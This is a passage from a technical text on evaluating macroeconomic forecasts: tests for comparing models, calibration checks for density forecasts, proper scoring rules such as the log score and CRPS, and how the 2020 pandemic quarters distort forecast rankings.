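| The same, with a significant Diebold–Mariano test | 0% | 1% | 5% | 36% |
| Model chosen on earlier data passes the Clark–West test | 7% | 13% | 23% | 85% |
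| Reality check over all ten | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SPA test over all ten | 1% | 5% | 9% | 43% |

All the tests in the table use the 5 percent level. The reality check never detected even a strong signal, while the SPA test detected it in 43 percent of cases without excess false alarms. The Clark–West test was much more powerful but gave too many false alarms when the predictors were random walks. That matters here because unemployment and interest rates behave much like random walks over short horizons.

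Gogas then ran the ten models on monthly US unemployment, using the latest 12 values as predictors. Cross-validation on data up to early 2010 selected one model for each horizon, and all four were linear. This method repeatedly fits a model to the earlier part of the training data and scores it on the months that follow. The software fitted the models once and forecast from every month between April 2010 and August 2025. The table compares the chosen models with the random walk and with gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees.

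| | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE, random walk | 0.824 | 1.375 | 1.711 | 2.000 |
| RMSE, chosen linear model | 0.901 | 1.654 | 2.312 | 2.323 |
| Chosen model relative to random walk | +9% | +20% | +35% | +16% |
| RMSE, gradient boosting | 0.835 | 1.230 | 1.469 | 1.614 |
| SPA p-value over the ten models | 0.766 | 0.317 | 0.245 | 0.116 |

In the test period, gradient boosting stands out among the ten models. Its 12-month RMSE is 19 percent below the random walk's, equivalent to a 35 percent reduction in MSFE. But nobody using the training data would have chosen it, and the SPA p-value, which accounts for the search over ten models, is 0.12. Gogas treats the result as a hypothesis to check on new data.

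The pandemic explains why such a large gain is not significant. Unemployment jumped from 4.4 to 14.8 percent in April 2020, which gave the one-month random walk an error of 10.4 percentage points. That month accounts for about 86 percent of its squared error over the 185 forecasts. The 12-month random walk missed the jump and then forecast that unemployment would still be at its peak a year later, although it fell quickly. Tree-based methods cannot predict a rate above the highest in their training data, which was 10.8 percent. This limit may have helped gradient boosting during the recovery but could have hurt it in a longer slump.

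All ten models remain in the 90 percent model confidence set at every horizon. At six months the set includes a linear regression whose RMSE is 57 percent higher than that of gradient boosting. The evidence is too weak to exclude even that model because most of it comes from one episode.

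## Checking whether density forecasts are calibrated

A density forecast made before April 2020 could have given a small probability to unemployment above 14 percent. Unemployment did exceed 14 percent that month, but a single outcome can't show whether the probability was right. Over many quarters, a researcher can check whether the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events occur as often as the stated probabilities imply.

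### Simulating the density

Bayesian models produce density forecasts by simulation. Estimation gives a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each set of parameter values is once the prior and the data are combined. For a VAR with stochastic volatility, Clark uses this procedure:

1. Draw one set of coefficients and current volatilities from the posterior.
2. Add a random step to the log of each shock's variance to get the next quarter's volatilities.
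3. Draw shocks of that size.
4. Put the shocks and the latest data into the VAR equations to get simulated values for the quarter.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to the longest horizon, here eight quarters, treating the simulated values as data.
6. Go back to step 1 with a new draw.

The made-up VAR from earlier forecast inflation of 2.3 percent. Suppose the latest inflation shocks had a standard deviation of 1 point. One posterior draw might lower the coefficient on past inflation from 0.8 to 0.75, which reduces the forecast to 2.15 percent. If the log variance then rises by 0.2, the standard deviation becomes 1.105 points. If the shock drawn is 0.6 standard deviations below zero, it equals −0.66 points, and simulated inflation is 1.49 percent.

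Clark keeps 10,000 such paths. Their mean is the point forecast, and the shortest range containing 70 percent of them is the 70 percent interval. In *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions*, Amir-Ahmadi, Mlikota and Stevanović (2025) let a few common factors drive all the coefficients and the volatilities. They simulate those factors forward before computing each path.

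### Coverage and the PIT

Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast intervals. Over a long record, 70 percent intervals should contain about 70 percent of outcomes. Higher coverage means the intervals were too wide on average, and lower coverage usually means they were too narrow. With 95 independent forecasts, the standard error of the coverage is 4.7 percentage points, so coverage between 61 and 79 percent is consistent with correct intervals.

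The misses should also be spread out over time. Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues forecast US output growth, inflation, the federal funds rate and a credit spread from 1980 to 2013. Their 68 percent intervals for the funds rate contained close to 68 percent of outcomes, but the misses were clustered and the intervals often failed a test of independence. Intervals that are too wide in calm years and too narrow in turbulent ones can still have the right average coverage.

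Coverage tests only one interval at a time. The probability integral transform (PIT) uses the whole density. It is the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the outcome:

$$z_t = P_t(y_t),$$

where $P_t$ is the forecast's cumulative distribution and $y_t$ is the outcome. If the density for inflation is normal with a mean of 2.3 and a standard deviation of 1, an outcome of 3.3 has a PIT of 0.84 and an outcome of 1.3 has a PIT of 0.16. With simulated paths, the PIT is simply the share of paths at or below the outcome.

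If the densities are correct, one outcome in five falls below the point that the forecast gave a 20 percent chance of not exceeding, and the same holds for every other percentage. The PITs are therefore uniform, meaning evenly spread between 0 and 1. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, express this through the density of the PIT,

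$$q_t(z_t) = \frac{f_t(y_t)}{p_t(y_t)},$$

where $f_t$ is the true density and $p_t$ the forecast. When the two are equal, the ratio is 1 everywhere. When the forecast is too wide, the true density is higher in the middle and lower in the tails, so a histogram of the PITs has a hump in the middle. A forecast that is too narrow produces peaks near 0 and 1, and one that is usually too high produces too many PITs near 0.

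PITs from correct one-quarter-ahead densities are also independent of each other. Each density uses all the relevant information in past data, so the new PIT is uniform whatever the earlier ones were. A run of high PITs means the forecaster could have used the latest errors to improve the next forecast.

This argument fails at longer horizons, where successive forecasts overlap and the same shocks affect several of them. Even correct $h$-quarter densities can then have PITs that are correlated up to $h-1$ quarters apart. Diebold and colleagues suggest splitting the PITs into $h$ groups, each containing every $h$-th forecast, and testing each group at the significance level divided by $h$. With 88 forecasts made two years ahead and an overall level of 5 percent, this leaves eight groups of 11, each tested at about 0.6 percent. Diebold and colleagues had thousands of daily stock returns, enough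 for such a split, but a quarterly study loses most of its power.

### Tests and what they miss

Diebold and colleagues prefer graphs to a formal test of uniformity, because a rejection does not show what is wrong with the density. They plot a histogram of the PITs, then the autocorrelations of the PITs' deviations from their mean and of the squares, cubes and fourth powers of those deviations. Autocorrelation in the deviations indicates that the forecasts missed movements in the mean, and autocorrelation in the squares indicates that they missed changes in volatility.

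Both kinds of graph are necessary. In one experiment, Diebold and colleagues simulated 8,000 observations with changing volatility, estimated their overall distribution from the first half, and used it as the forecast for every period of the second half. The histogram was almost flat, but the squared deviations were strongly correlated. The histogram is also noisy in a short macroeconomic record. With 95 forecasts and ten bars, a correct density gives an expected count of 9.5 per bar, but counts from 5 to 14 would be common.

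A formal test for smaller samples comes from Berkowitz (1998), in *Evaluating the Forecasts of Risk Models*. It converts each PIT into the value that has the same cumulative probability under the standard normal distribution, so that 0.84 becomes 1 and 0.16 becomes −1. If the densities are correct, the converted values $n_t$ are independent and standard normal. Berkowitz fits the equation

$$n_t - \mu = \rho(n_{t-1} - \mu) + \varepsilon_t$$

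and tests jointly whether $\mu$ and $\rho$ are 0 and the variance of $\varepsilon_t$ is 1. The statistic is twice the gap between the log-likelihood with freely estimated values and the log-likelihood with these values imposed. The test rejects at the 5 percent level when it exceeds 7.81. Berkowitz reports good power with as few as 100 observations.

In exchange for this power, the test checks only the mean, the variance and the correlation between neighbouring quarters, so it can miss skewness, fat tails and clustered volatility. It would usually pass the single fixed density in the experiment above, whose converted values have the right mean and variance and no correlation in levels. *Evaluating Risk Models with Likelihood Ratio Tests* describes three cases in which tests of this type fail to detect wrong densities, and recommends using such tests together with other diagnostics.

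Malte Knüppel's 2015 test evaluates forecasts several quarters ahead without splitting the sample. It rescales each PIT to $s_t = \sqrt{12}\,(z_t - 0.5)$. If the PITs are uniform, the averages of $s$, $s^2$, $s^3$ and $s^4$ should be close to 0, 1, 0 and 1.8. The test measures how far the averages are from these values using a long-run variance, as the Diebold–Mariano test does. Because it allows for dependence between PITs, it cannot detect dependence that a correct forecast would not have. Its estimate of the long-run variance is also noisy in a short window.

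Rossi and Sekhposyan (2014), in *Evaluating predictive densities of US output growth and inflation*, show how much the choice of test matters. They estimated 32 small inflation models, most of them autoregressions with one added predictor, on rolling windows of 40 quarters and gave each a normal density. The table shows how many of the 32 failed each test at the 5 percent level when forecasting one quarter ahead.

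| Test | Property checked | Models rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Uniformity, by the largest gap between the two distributions | 0 |
| Anderson–Darling | Uniformity, with extra weight on the tails | 32 |
| Ljung–Box on the PITs | Correlation over time | 0 |
| Ljung–Box on their squared deviations | Correlation over time in volatility | 28 |

A researcher who ran only the first and third tests would have accepted every model. The densities were wrong mainly in the tails and in how they handled volatility. Averages across models did better. An equal-weighted average was well calibrated for output growth. An average that gave more weight to the more probable models was best for inflation one quarter ahead. Both averages still failed some tests at other horizons or for the other variable.

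Rossi and Sekhposyan also tested whether the distribution of the PITs stayed the same over time, because PITs that are too high in one decade and too low in the next can still be uniform overall. They found more instability one year ahead than one quarter ahead, and more for output growth than for inflation.

None of these tests accounts for errors in the estimated parameters. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2016), in *Alternative Tests for Correct Specification of Conditional Predictive Densities*, proposed tests that include these errors in the null hypothesis, and applied them to the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Giacomini and White took a similar approach for point forecasts. Passing Rossi and Sekhposyan's tests is evidence that the densities are calibrated as issued, but it does not establish that the underlying model is correct, because estimation errors can offset a mistake in the model.

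### Clark's real-time test of stochastic volatility

Clark applied several of these checks to real-time forecasts of GDP growth, unemployment, GDP price inflation and the federal funds rate. The 95 forecast origins run from the first quarter of 1985 to the third quarter of 2008. The main Bayesian VARs have a steady-state prior, which pulls the long-run forecasts towards chosen values, such as 3 percent for GDP growth. Clark estimated them with constant and with stochastic volatility, on expanding samples that start in 1961 and on rolling windows of 80 quarters.

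The table shows how many outcomes fell inside the 70 percent intervals one quarter ahead.

| | Constant volatility, expanding | Constant volatility, rolling | Stochastic volatility, rolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 88.4% | 85.3% | 70.5% |
| Unemployment | 86.3% | 84.2% | 72.6% |
| Inflation | 84.2% | 73.7% | 71.6% |
| Federal funds rate | 94.7% | 90.5% | 78.9% |

The intervals were too wide with constant volatility because the estimation samples included the turbulent years before the mid-1980s. Rolling windows dropped some of those years but helped much less than stochastic volatility, except for inflation. Stochastic volatility worked almost as well on expanding samples, with coverage of 70 to 80 percent. It also helped autoregressions, lowering their coverage from 86–95 percent to 65–73 percent.

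The difference also shows in individual forecasts. At the end of 1995, after a decade of calm, the model with stochastic volatility gave much narrower distributions than the rolling model with constant volatility. In the third quarter of 2008 it gave wider distributions for unemployment, inflation and the funds rate, because its volatility estimates had responded faster to the recent rise in volatility.

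Berkowitz's test gives a stricter check. The next table shows the variance of the converted PITs, which should be 1, and the test's p-value.

| | Constant volatility, expanding: variance | p-value | Stochastic volatility, rolling: variance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.44 | 0.000 | 0.85 | 0.172 |
| Unemployment | 0.56 | 0.000 | 0.88 | 0.075 |
| Inflation | 0.64 | 0.006 | 1.00 | 0.710 |
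| Federal funds rate | 0.21 | 0.000 | 0.76 | 0.000 |

With stochastic volatility, only the funds rate forecasts still fail the calibration test at the 5 percent level. The variance of their converted PITs is not significantly different from 1, but the correlation from one quarter to the next is about 0.48. The Federal Reserve often moves its rate in one direction for several quarters, which probably explains why the model kept missing on the same side.

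Clark also compared log scores, calculated as minus twice the log of the density a forecast placed at the outcome, so lower is better. For all four variables together, adding stochastic volatility to the rolling model lowered the score one quarter ahead from 8.53 to 7.35, which means the density at the outcomes was about 1.8 times as high by geometric average. Most of the gain came from the funds rate. The improvement was significant one and two quarters ahead (p-values of 0.000 and 0.021), but not one or two years ahead (0.393 and 0.106).

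The point forecasts improved less. One quarter ahead, stochastic volatility lowered the rolling model's RMSE, relative to that of an autoregression, from 1.08 to 0.94 for the funds rate and from 1.09 to 1.06 for GDP growth, with smaller gains for unemployment and inflation. Point forecasts can improve because the model gives turbulent quarters less weight when it estimates the coefficients. Two years ahead, the relative RMSE for inflation fell from 1.04 to 0.98, but forecasts of the other variables improved little or not at all. The steady-state prior improved the two-year inflation forecasts far more, cutting the rolling VAR's relative RMSE from 1.79 to 1.04.

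### The right coverage for the wrong reason

Coverage of the funds rate two years ahead gives a misleading picture of Clark's models. The table compares three versions, all with rolling estimation.

| Two-year-ahead funds rate | Coverage of 70% interval | RMSE relative to autoregression | Log score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bayesian VAR | 70.5% | 0.97 | 4.75 |
| With trends and steady-state prior | 73.9% | 0.79 | 4.41 |
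| With stochastic volatility as well | 62.5% | 0.78 | 4.43 |

The plain VAR has almost perfect coverage, with 29.5 percent of outcomes outside its intervals. But 27.3 percent of outcomes (24 forecasts) fell below the interval and only 2.2 percent (2 forecasts) fell above it, while a well-placed interval would have about 15 percent on each side.

One quarter ahead, the same model's intervals were too wide, with 92.6 percent coverage, and its forecasts were too high by an average of 0.16 points. As the horizon lengthens, a VAR's forecasts move towards the long-run level implied by its coefficients, which here was too high. Two years ahead, the average error had grown to 1.25 points. Clark concludes that the interval was probably still too wide, but had shifted up so far that many outcomes fell below it. Coverage approached 70 percent because these two errors offset each other.

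A histogram of the PITs would show the problem as a cluster of low values. The log score and the RMSE also show it, with the plain VAR the worst of the three models on both. The model with stochastic volatility looks worst on coverage, but its shortfall from 70 percent is not significant, given that the 88 overlapping forecasts contain only 11 separate two-year periods.

### Calibrated but uninformative

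A forecast can pass every calibration test and still be of little use. Suppose that inflation each quarter is 2 percent plus two independent normal terms, $x$ and $e$, each with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 point, and that $x$ is known in advance. One forecaster uses $x$ and issues a normal density centred on $2 + x$ with a standard deviation of 1. Another ignores $x$ and always issues a normal density centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 1.41. Both forecasts are calibrated, but the second is less precise because it leaves out $x$.

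Both densities are correct given the information each forecaster uses. Their PITs are uniform and independent, and each forecaster's 70 percent interval contains 70 percent of outcomes, so no test based on PITs could tell the two forecasters apart, however long the record. But the first forecaster's interval is 2.07 points wide and the second's is 2.93. When $x$ is 2, the first forecaster gives an 84 percent chance that inflation will exceed 3 percent, and the second gives 24 percent.

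The sharpness of a density is how narrow it is. Among calibrated forecasts, the sharper one is more useful, so Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues report the average width of their intervals alongside the coverage. Their factor models gave intervals for output growth up to 20 percent narrower than those from a standard time-varying-parameter VAR. The narrower intervals were an improvement at horizons of a year or more, where coverage was above 68 percent. They also compare the models by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which depends on both calibration and sharpness, because comparing width alone would favor overconfident models.

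## Scoring density forecasts and the weight of extreme quarters

A scoring rule compares a density forecast with the outcome and gives one number per quarter, as squared error does for a point forecast. Researchers rank density forecasts by their average scores over the evaluation window. The two common rules are the log score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Some other plausible rules fail because they reward forecasters for reporting densities they do not believe.

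### Rules that reward honest forecasts

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70 percent chance that inflation will exceed 2 percent next year. One simple rule gives a score equal to the probability the forecaster assigned to the actual outcome. If the forecaster reports a probability $p$, the expected score is $0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$, which is largest when $p$ is 1, so the best strategy is to claim certainty. If the score is the logarithm of that probability instead, its expected value is $0.7\ln p + 0.3\ln(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.7$. An honest report of 70 percent has an expected score of −0.61, compared with −0.76 for an exaggerated report of 90 percent.

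A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. For a score $S$ where higher is better, this means

$$E_G\,S(G, Y) \ge E_G\,S(F, Y)$$

for every pair of distributions $F$ and $G$, where $E_G$ is the average over outcomes $Y$ drawn from $G$. The rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $F$ and $G$ are the same. Forecasters do not know the true distribution, but they can do this calculation with the distribution they believe in, so an honest report has the best score they can expect. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) lists both the log score and the CRPS as strictly proper.

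The log score is the logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome, $\ln f(y)$. Higher is better here, but many papers reverse the sign and Clark multiplies the score by −2, so lower is better in those papers. If the true density is $g$, reporting $f$ instead of $g$ lowers the expected score by $\int g \ln(g/f)$. This loss is never negative, because $\ln x \le x - 1$ implies $\int g\ln(f/g) \le \int (f - g) = 0$.

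The CRPS works with the cumulative distribution $F$:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\right)^2 dz.$$

$F(z)$ is the probability that the forecast gave to an outcome $y$ at or below $z$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ is 1 if $y \le z$ and 0 otherwise. The CRPS adds up the squared errors of yes-or-no forecasts, one for each threshold $z$. If the true probability at a threshold is $G(z)$, the expected squared error there is $(F(z)-G(z))^2 + G(z)(1-G(z))$, which is smallest when $F(z) = G(z)$. The CRPS is in the units of the variable, and lower is better. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one number, it equals the absolute error.

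### One extreme quarter against many quiet ones

For a normal forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, let $z = (y-\mu)/\sigma$, and let $\phi$ and $\Phi$ be the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. Then

$$\text{log score} = -\ln\sigma - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi) - \tfrac{1}{2}z^2,$$

$$\text{CRPS} = \sigma\left[z\,(2\Phi(z)-1) + 2\phi(z) - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right].$$

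Suppose forecast A for inflation is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and forecast B has the same mean but a standard deviation of 2. The table gives their scores in a quiet quarter, when inflation is 2.5 percent, and in an extreme quarter, when it is 8 percent.

| | Forecast A | Forecast B | Better forecast, and by how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score at 2.5 | −1.04 | −1.64 | A, by 0.60 |
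| Log score at 8 | −18.92 | −6.11 | B, by 12.8 |
| CRPS at 2.5 | 0.331 | 0.517 | A, by 0.19 |
| CRPS at 8 | 5.436 | 4.873 | B, by 0.56 |

Under the log score, the extreme quarter cancels about 21 quiet ones. Under the CRPS it cancels about 3.

The difference grows with the size of the miss. If the outcome is $d$ points from the common mean, B's lead in log score is $\tfrac{3}{8}d^2 - 0.69$, which has no upper limit. At an outcome of 12 percent, the lead is 36.8, enough to offset its losses in 61 quiet quarters. B's lead in CRPS can never exceed $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 0.564, because for a very large miss both forecasts' CRPS values are close to the absolute error and differ only because of their spreads.

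Whether the log score gives the extreme quarter too much weight depends on what the researcher wants to learn. If either A or B must be the true distribution, an outcome of 8 is overwhelming evidence for B, since it is six standard deviations from A's mean and its density is about 360,000 times higher under B. In practice both forecasts are wrong, and proper rules can then rank them differently, as Du (2020) stresses in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*.

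Du argues for always including the log score because it is local, meaning that it depends only on the density at the outcome, whereas the CRPS can favour a forecast that all but ruled the outcome out. Suppose one forecaster says that inflation will be very close to either 1 or 3 percent, with equal chances and a standard deviation of 0.1 around each, and another gives a normal density with mean 2 and standard deviation 3. If inflation turns out to be 2 percent, the first forecaster gets the better CRPS, 0.47 against 0.70, despite having treated that outcome as practically impossible. Du also notes that transforming the variable does not change which of two forecasts has the better log score. Researchers who forecast the logit of unemployment, as Cogley and Sargent do, would therefore get the same ranking from the rate itself. The ranking by CRPS can change under such a transformation.

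The log score is local, meaning that it depends only on the density a forecast assigned to the actual outcome, while the CRPS also rewards probability placed close to the outcome. Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2016), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, call the choice between these properties "ultimately subjective", so a careful study reports both scores.

### Scores from simulated paths

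A Bayesian model usually delivers thousands of simulated outcomes $X_1, \dots, X_m$, not a formula for the density. This is no obstacle for the CRPS, which the researcher can compute directly from them:

$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}|X_i - y| - \frac{1}{2m^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|X_i - X_j|.$$

With four simulated values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and an outcome of 3, the first term is 1, the second is 0.625, and the CRPS is 0.375.

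The log score is computed from the forecast density at the outcome, but a finite set of simulated values has no density. Kernel smoothing can supply one by replacing each simulated value with a narrow bell curve and averaging the curves. It fails in the tails, where the log score is most sensitive. If a researcher draws 10,000 values from forecast A, the largest will typically be around 5.9. With the usual width for the bell curves, 0.17 points, the smoothed density at an outcome of 8 gives a log score of about −90, but the correct score is −18.9. If the largest value were 6.5 instead, the score would be about −48. The score in an extreme quarter therefore depends mostly on one random draw.

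Some economists fit a normal distribution to the mean and variance of the simulated values instead. This is stable, but the score then depends only on the mean and variance and ignores the fat tails that stochastic volatility produces. If half the draws come from a distribution with standard deviation 1 and half from one with standard deviation 3, an outcome 10 points from the mean has a true log score of −8.3, but the normal approximation gives −11.7.

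Krüger and colleagues recommend averaging the forecast densities from each posterior draw rather than estimating a density from simulated outcomes. Given one draw of the coefficients and volatilities, next quarter's forecast from a VAR with normal shocks is normal, so the researcher can compute its density at the outcome exactly and then average over the draws. In their simulations, averaging 50 of these densities approximated the true distribution better, by the log score, than kernel smoothing 20,000 simulated values. They also forecast US GDP growth for 74 quarters between 1996 and 2014, running the same estimation 16 times with different random numbers. Averaging densities gave the most stable scores at every sample size, while scores from kernel smoothing varied widely between runs when the samples were small.

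### Testing the difference and weighting the tails

Gianni Amisano and Raffaella Giacomini proposed the standard test for comparing log scores in 2007. For two forecast densities $f_t$ and $g_t$, the researcher computes

$$w(y_t)\left[\ln f_t(y_t) - \ln g_t(y_t)\right]$$

in each quarter and applies the Diebold–Mariano test to the results. The weight $w$ can be 1 everywhere, or larger in the tails for a researcher who cares most about extreme outcomes. The theory builds on Giacomini and White's and assumes a rolling estimation window.

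Extreme quarters affect the test through both the average and the standard error. If A leads by 0.60 in each of 80 quiet quarters and loses by 12.8 in one extreme quarter, the statistic is 2.6 in A's favour. A second such loss reduces the statistic to 1.2, which is no longer significant, although A was better in 80 of the 82 quarters.

Log scores should be compared by subtraction, as this test does, and not as percentages. Measuring inflation as 0.02 instead of 2 percent adds 4.6 to every log score, which leaves differences unchanged but alters every ratio. Ferreira and colleagues report changes of +30.8, −161.8 and −55.5 percent in weighted log scores for output growth at one, two and three quarters ahead, relative to a model without skewness. Readers can learn little about the size of any gain from such percentages.

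Tilmann Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan showed in 2011 that multiplying a proper score by a weight $w$ that depends on the outcome makes it improper. If the true density is $g$, the forecast with the best expected score is then proportional to $w \times g$, so a forecaster gains by exaggerating the probability of outcomes with high weights. Scoring only the extreme quarters is a special case, with a weight of 1 for them and 0 for the rest.

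Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that scoring only the cases with extreme outcomes can reverse a ranking, for point forecasts as well as densities. They simulate outcomes as the sum of a part that forecasters can know, with variance 1/3, and unpredictable noise with variance 2/3. One forecaster uses the known part correctly. Another, whom they call the extremist, always adds 2.5 to it. Over all 10,000 cases, the mean squared error is 0.67 for the first forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. In the cases where the outcome was among the top 5 percent, the errors are 2.12 and 1.61, so the extremist looks better. The log score, for which higher is better, reverses in the same way. The first forecaster scores −1.22 and the extremist −5.90 over all cases, but they score −2.30 and −1.88 in the top 5 percent.

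Two weighted scores emphasise the tails and remain proper. The threshold-weighted CRPS applies the weight to the thresholds inside the integral instead of to the outcome. To focus on inflation above $r$, a researcher integrates from $r$ upwards. The censored log score is $\ln f(y)$ when the outcome is above $r$, and otherwise the logarithm of the forecast probability of inflation below $r$. Both scores therefore penalise forecasts that exaggerate the risk of high inflation in quarters when it does not occur.

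Lerch and colleagues compared these approaches on real-time forecasts of US inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. The table shows results for forecasts one quarter ahead. High-inflation quarters are those when prices rose by more than 0.98 percent, or about 4 percent a year. Roughly one quarter in ten meets this definition. Lower values are better in every column.

| Model | CRPS, all quarters | CRPS, high-inflation quarters only | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
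|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 0.167 | 0.214 | 0.026 |
| Autoregression with drifting coefficients and stochastic volatility | 0.143 | 0.236 | 0.018 |
| VAR | 0.170 | 0.203 | 0.027 |
| VAR with drifting coefficients and stochastic volatility | 0.162 | 0.302 | 0.022 |

The second model ranks first on both proper scores but third when the comparison includes only high-inflation quarters. In those quarters, every model also appears to forecast inflation better four quarters ahead than for the current quarter, which can't reflect real skill.

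Weighting the tails does not give a researcher more evidence about them. Lerch and colleagues found that tests using the weighted scores generally gave larger p-values, and that in simulations they were rarely better than unweighted ones at detecting the better forecast. If the threshold is so high that no outcome passes it, the score favours whichever forecast gave the tail less probability, even if the tail is fat. Weighting also makes a single extreme quarter count for more. For forecasts A and B, with a threshold of 5 percent, the quarter at 8 percent offsets about 54 quiet quarters under the threshold-weighted CRPS and about 190 under the censored log score, because the weighted scores hardly distinguish the forecasts in quiet quarters.

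### What 2020 did to long records

The quarterly average of US unemployment rose from 3.8 percent in the first quarter of 2020 to 13.0 percent in the second. Suppose two normal forecasts for the second quarter were both centred on 3.8, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.6 points, and that 0.3 was the correct standard deviation for ordinary quarters. The narrower forecast's log score is higher by 0.32 on average in an ordinary quarter. In the second quarter of 2020 it is lower by 352, which is as much as the narrower forecast would gain in about 1,100 ordinary quarters, or 275 years. Under the CRPS, its loss in that quarter equals its gain over only about six ordinary quarters.

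Published comparisons contain gaps of this size. Ferreira and colleagues tested a VAR in which volatility and skewness can affect the economy against a version without those effects. The fuller model's cumulative log-score gain for output growth was 9.8 during the Great Inflation, the high-inflation years at the start of their test, and 1,108.2 during their Covid period, or 221.6 a quarter on average. Yet the two models' RMSEs for output growth over the whole window from 1975 differ by less than 2 percent at every horizon. The Covid gain reflects the very low probability that the restricted model gave to what happened in a handful of quarters, rather than a general advantage in forecasting output.

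A few months decide the ranking in Shang and Woźniak (2026), *Identification Verification for Structural Vector Autoregressions with Sparse Heterogeneous Markov Switching Heteroskedasticity*. They forecast ten monthly US series jointly, including consumer prices and the federal funds rate, one month ahead from January 2016, with data to September 2025. In their models the variances of the shocks switch between regimes, either all together or separately for each shock. The table gives each model's average log score minus that of a benchmark whose variances change on preset dates, and its RMSE relative to the same benchmark.

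| Volatility model | Log score minus benchmark | Relative RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Two regimes, separate switching | −4.775 | 0.978 |
| Twenty regimes, separate switching | 0.179 | 0.983 |
| Two regimes, joint switching | 0.566 | 0.977 |
| Twenty regimes, joint switching | 1.595 | 0.986 |
| Stochastic volatility | 0.761 | 0.988 |

The first model has almost the best point forecasts and by far the worst density score. Shang and Woźniak trace the poor score mainly to March 2020, April 2020 and March 2021. Without these three months, the model does about as well as the other switching models. An average shortfall of 4.775 log points over about 116 months totals about 550, so each of the three months lowered the model's total score by well over 100 log points. The benchmark also benefited somewhat from hindsight, because it includes a separate variance regime for the six months from March 2020,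 which nobody could have specified in February 2020.

A few extreme quarters can put a model ahead of its competitors as well as behind them. *Fast and Order-invariant Inference in Bayesian VARs with Non-Parametric Shocks* (2023) forecasts inflation, GDP growth and unemployment from 1977 to early 2022, and attributes the good density scores of its flexible shock distributions largely to the pandemic and the financial crisis. *Nowcasting in a Pandemic using Non-Parametric Mixed Frequency VARs* (2020) reports that its tree-based model's lead grew substantially when the test included the first half of 2020, because the model widened its densities in time. Adapting quickly is a merit, but the evidence that these models do so comes from one or two episodes.

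### Whether to drop the pandemic observations

A researcher can drop the pandemic months when estimating a model, choosing the data a forecast starts from, or scoring the forecasts, and the case for doing so differs at each stage.

There is a strong case for giving extreme months little weight in estimation. Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, fitted a monthly VAR to US unemployment, employment, consumption and prices up to May 2020. Treating the last three months as ordinary data gave explosive and unreasonable results. They multiplied the shocks in each of these months by an unknown scale factor and estimated it with the model's other parameters, which gave those months very little weight. The estimated factors were around 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May. The resulting coefficients were very similar to those from data ending in February 2020,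 so dropping the three months was acceptable for estimation.

Leaving out the pandemic data was not acceptable for density forecasts, because a model estimated without them gives densities based on the calm years before. Lenza and Primiceri assumed that the scale factor would shrink back towards normal by about 20 percent a month after May, which gave a much wider range of possible recoveries. They wrote in their 2020 abstract that disregarding the recent data "vastly underestimates uncertainty". The published version, Lenza and Primiceri (2022), *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020*, says only that it "may underestimate" uncertainty.

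Frank Schorfheide and Dongho Song found that, shortly after the outbreak, a model estimated on pre-pandemic data gave better forecasts. Ng (2021), in *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations After COVID-19*, replies that this "cannot be a sustained solution", since the gap between the estimation sample and the present keeps growing. Ng prefers to use indicators of the disease itself to remove the pandemic's effect from the data.

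Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*, object to fixing the dates of outliers in advance. Ordinary stochastic volatility treats every rise in volatility as permanent, so its densities became very wide after April 2020. They add a second factor that is normally 1 but occasionally jumps to between 2 and 20 for one month, and the model estimates when this happens. A variant that also allows fat-tailed shocks was modestly more accurate than ordinary stochastic volatility over 1975–2017, a period that excludes the pandemic. The version without fat tails fitted the pandemic best, and ordinary stochastic volatility fitted best in the calm years from 1985 to 2007.

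They also point out that down-weighting an outlier in estimation does not remove its effect on the forecast. If a variable is 10 points above normal and in the model 90 percent of any deviation lasts into the next month, the three-month forecast is still 7.3 points above normal, no matter how the researcher estimated the 90 percent. Treating the extreme months as missing data avoids this, but it ignores the chance of further outliers and can make the forecast densities considerably narrower.

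The case for leaving the pandemic out of the scoring is weaker. In its favour, no statistical model could have predicted the lockdowns, and the difference between two models' scores in April 2020 may reflect little more than how wide their densities were. Point forecasts have a similar problem. In Gogas's test, April 2020 dominated the random walk's one-month squared error for unemployment, and an average like that is of little use to someone choosing a model for ordinary times.

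The argument against leaving out 2020 is that researchers do so because of what happened that year, and choosing quarters by their outcomes makes the score improper. If a study ignores every outcome beyond some limit, the best-scoring density is the true one cut off at that limit, which rewards forecasters for ignoring the risk of a crisis. The same happens with point forecasts. In the earlier example of an 80 percent chance of 2 percent inflation and a 20 percent chance of 7 percent, the best forecast under squared loss is 3 percent. If the study later drops the quarters in which inflation reached 7 percent, a forecaster who always predicted 2 percent has no errors, while one who always predicted 3 percent is wrong by a percentage point every quarter.

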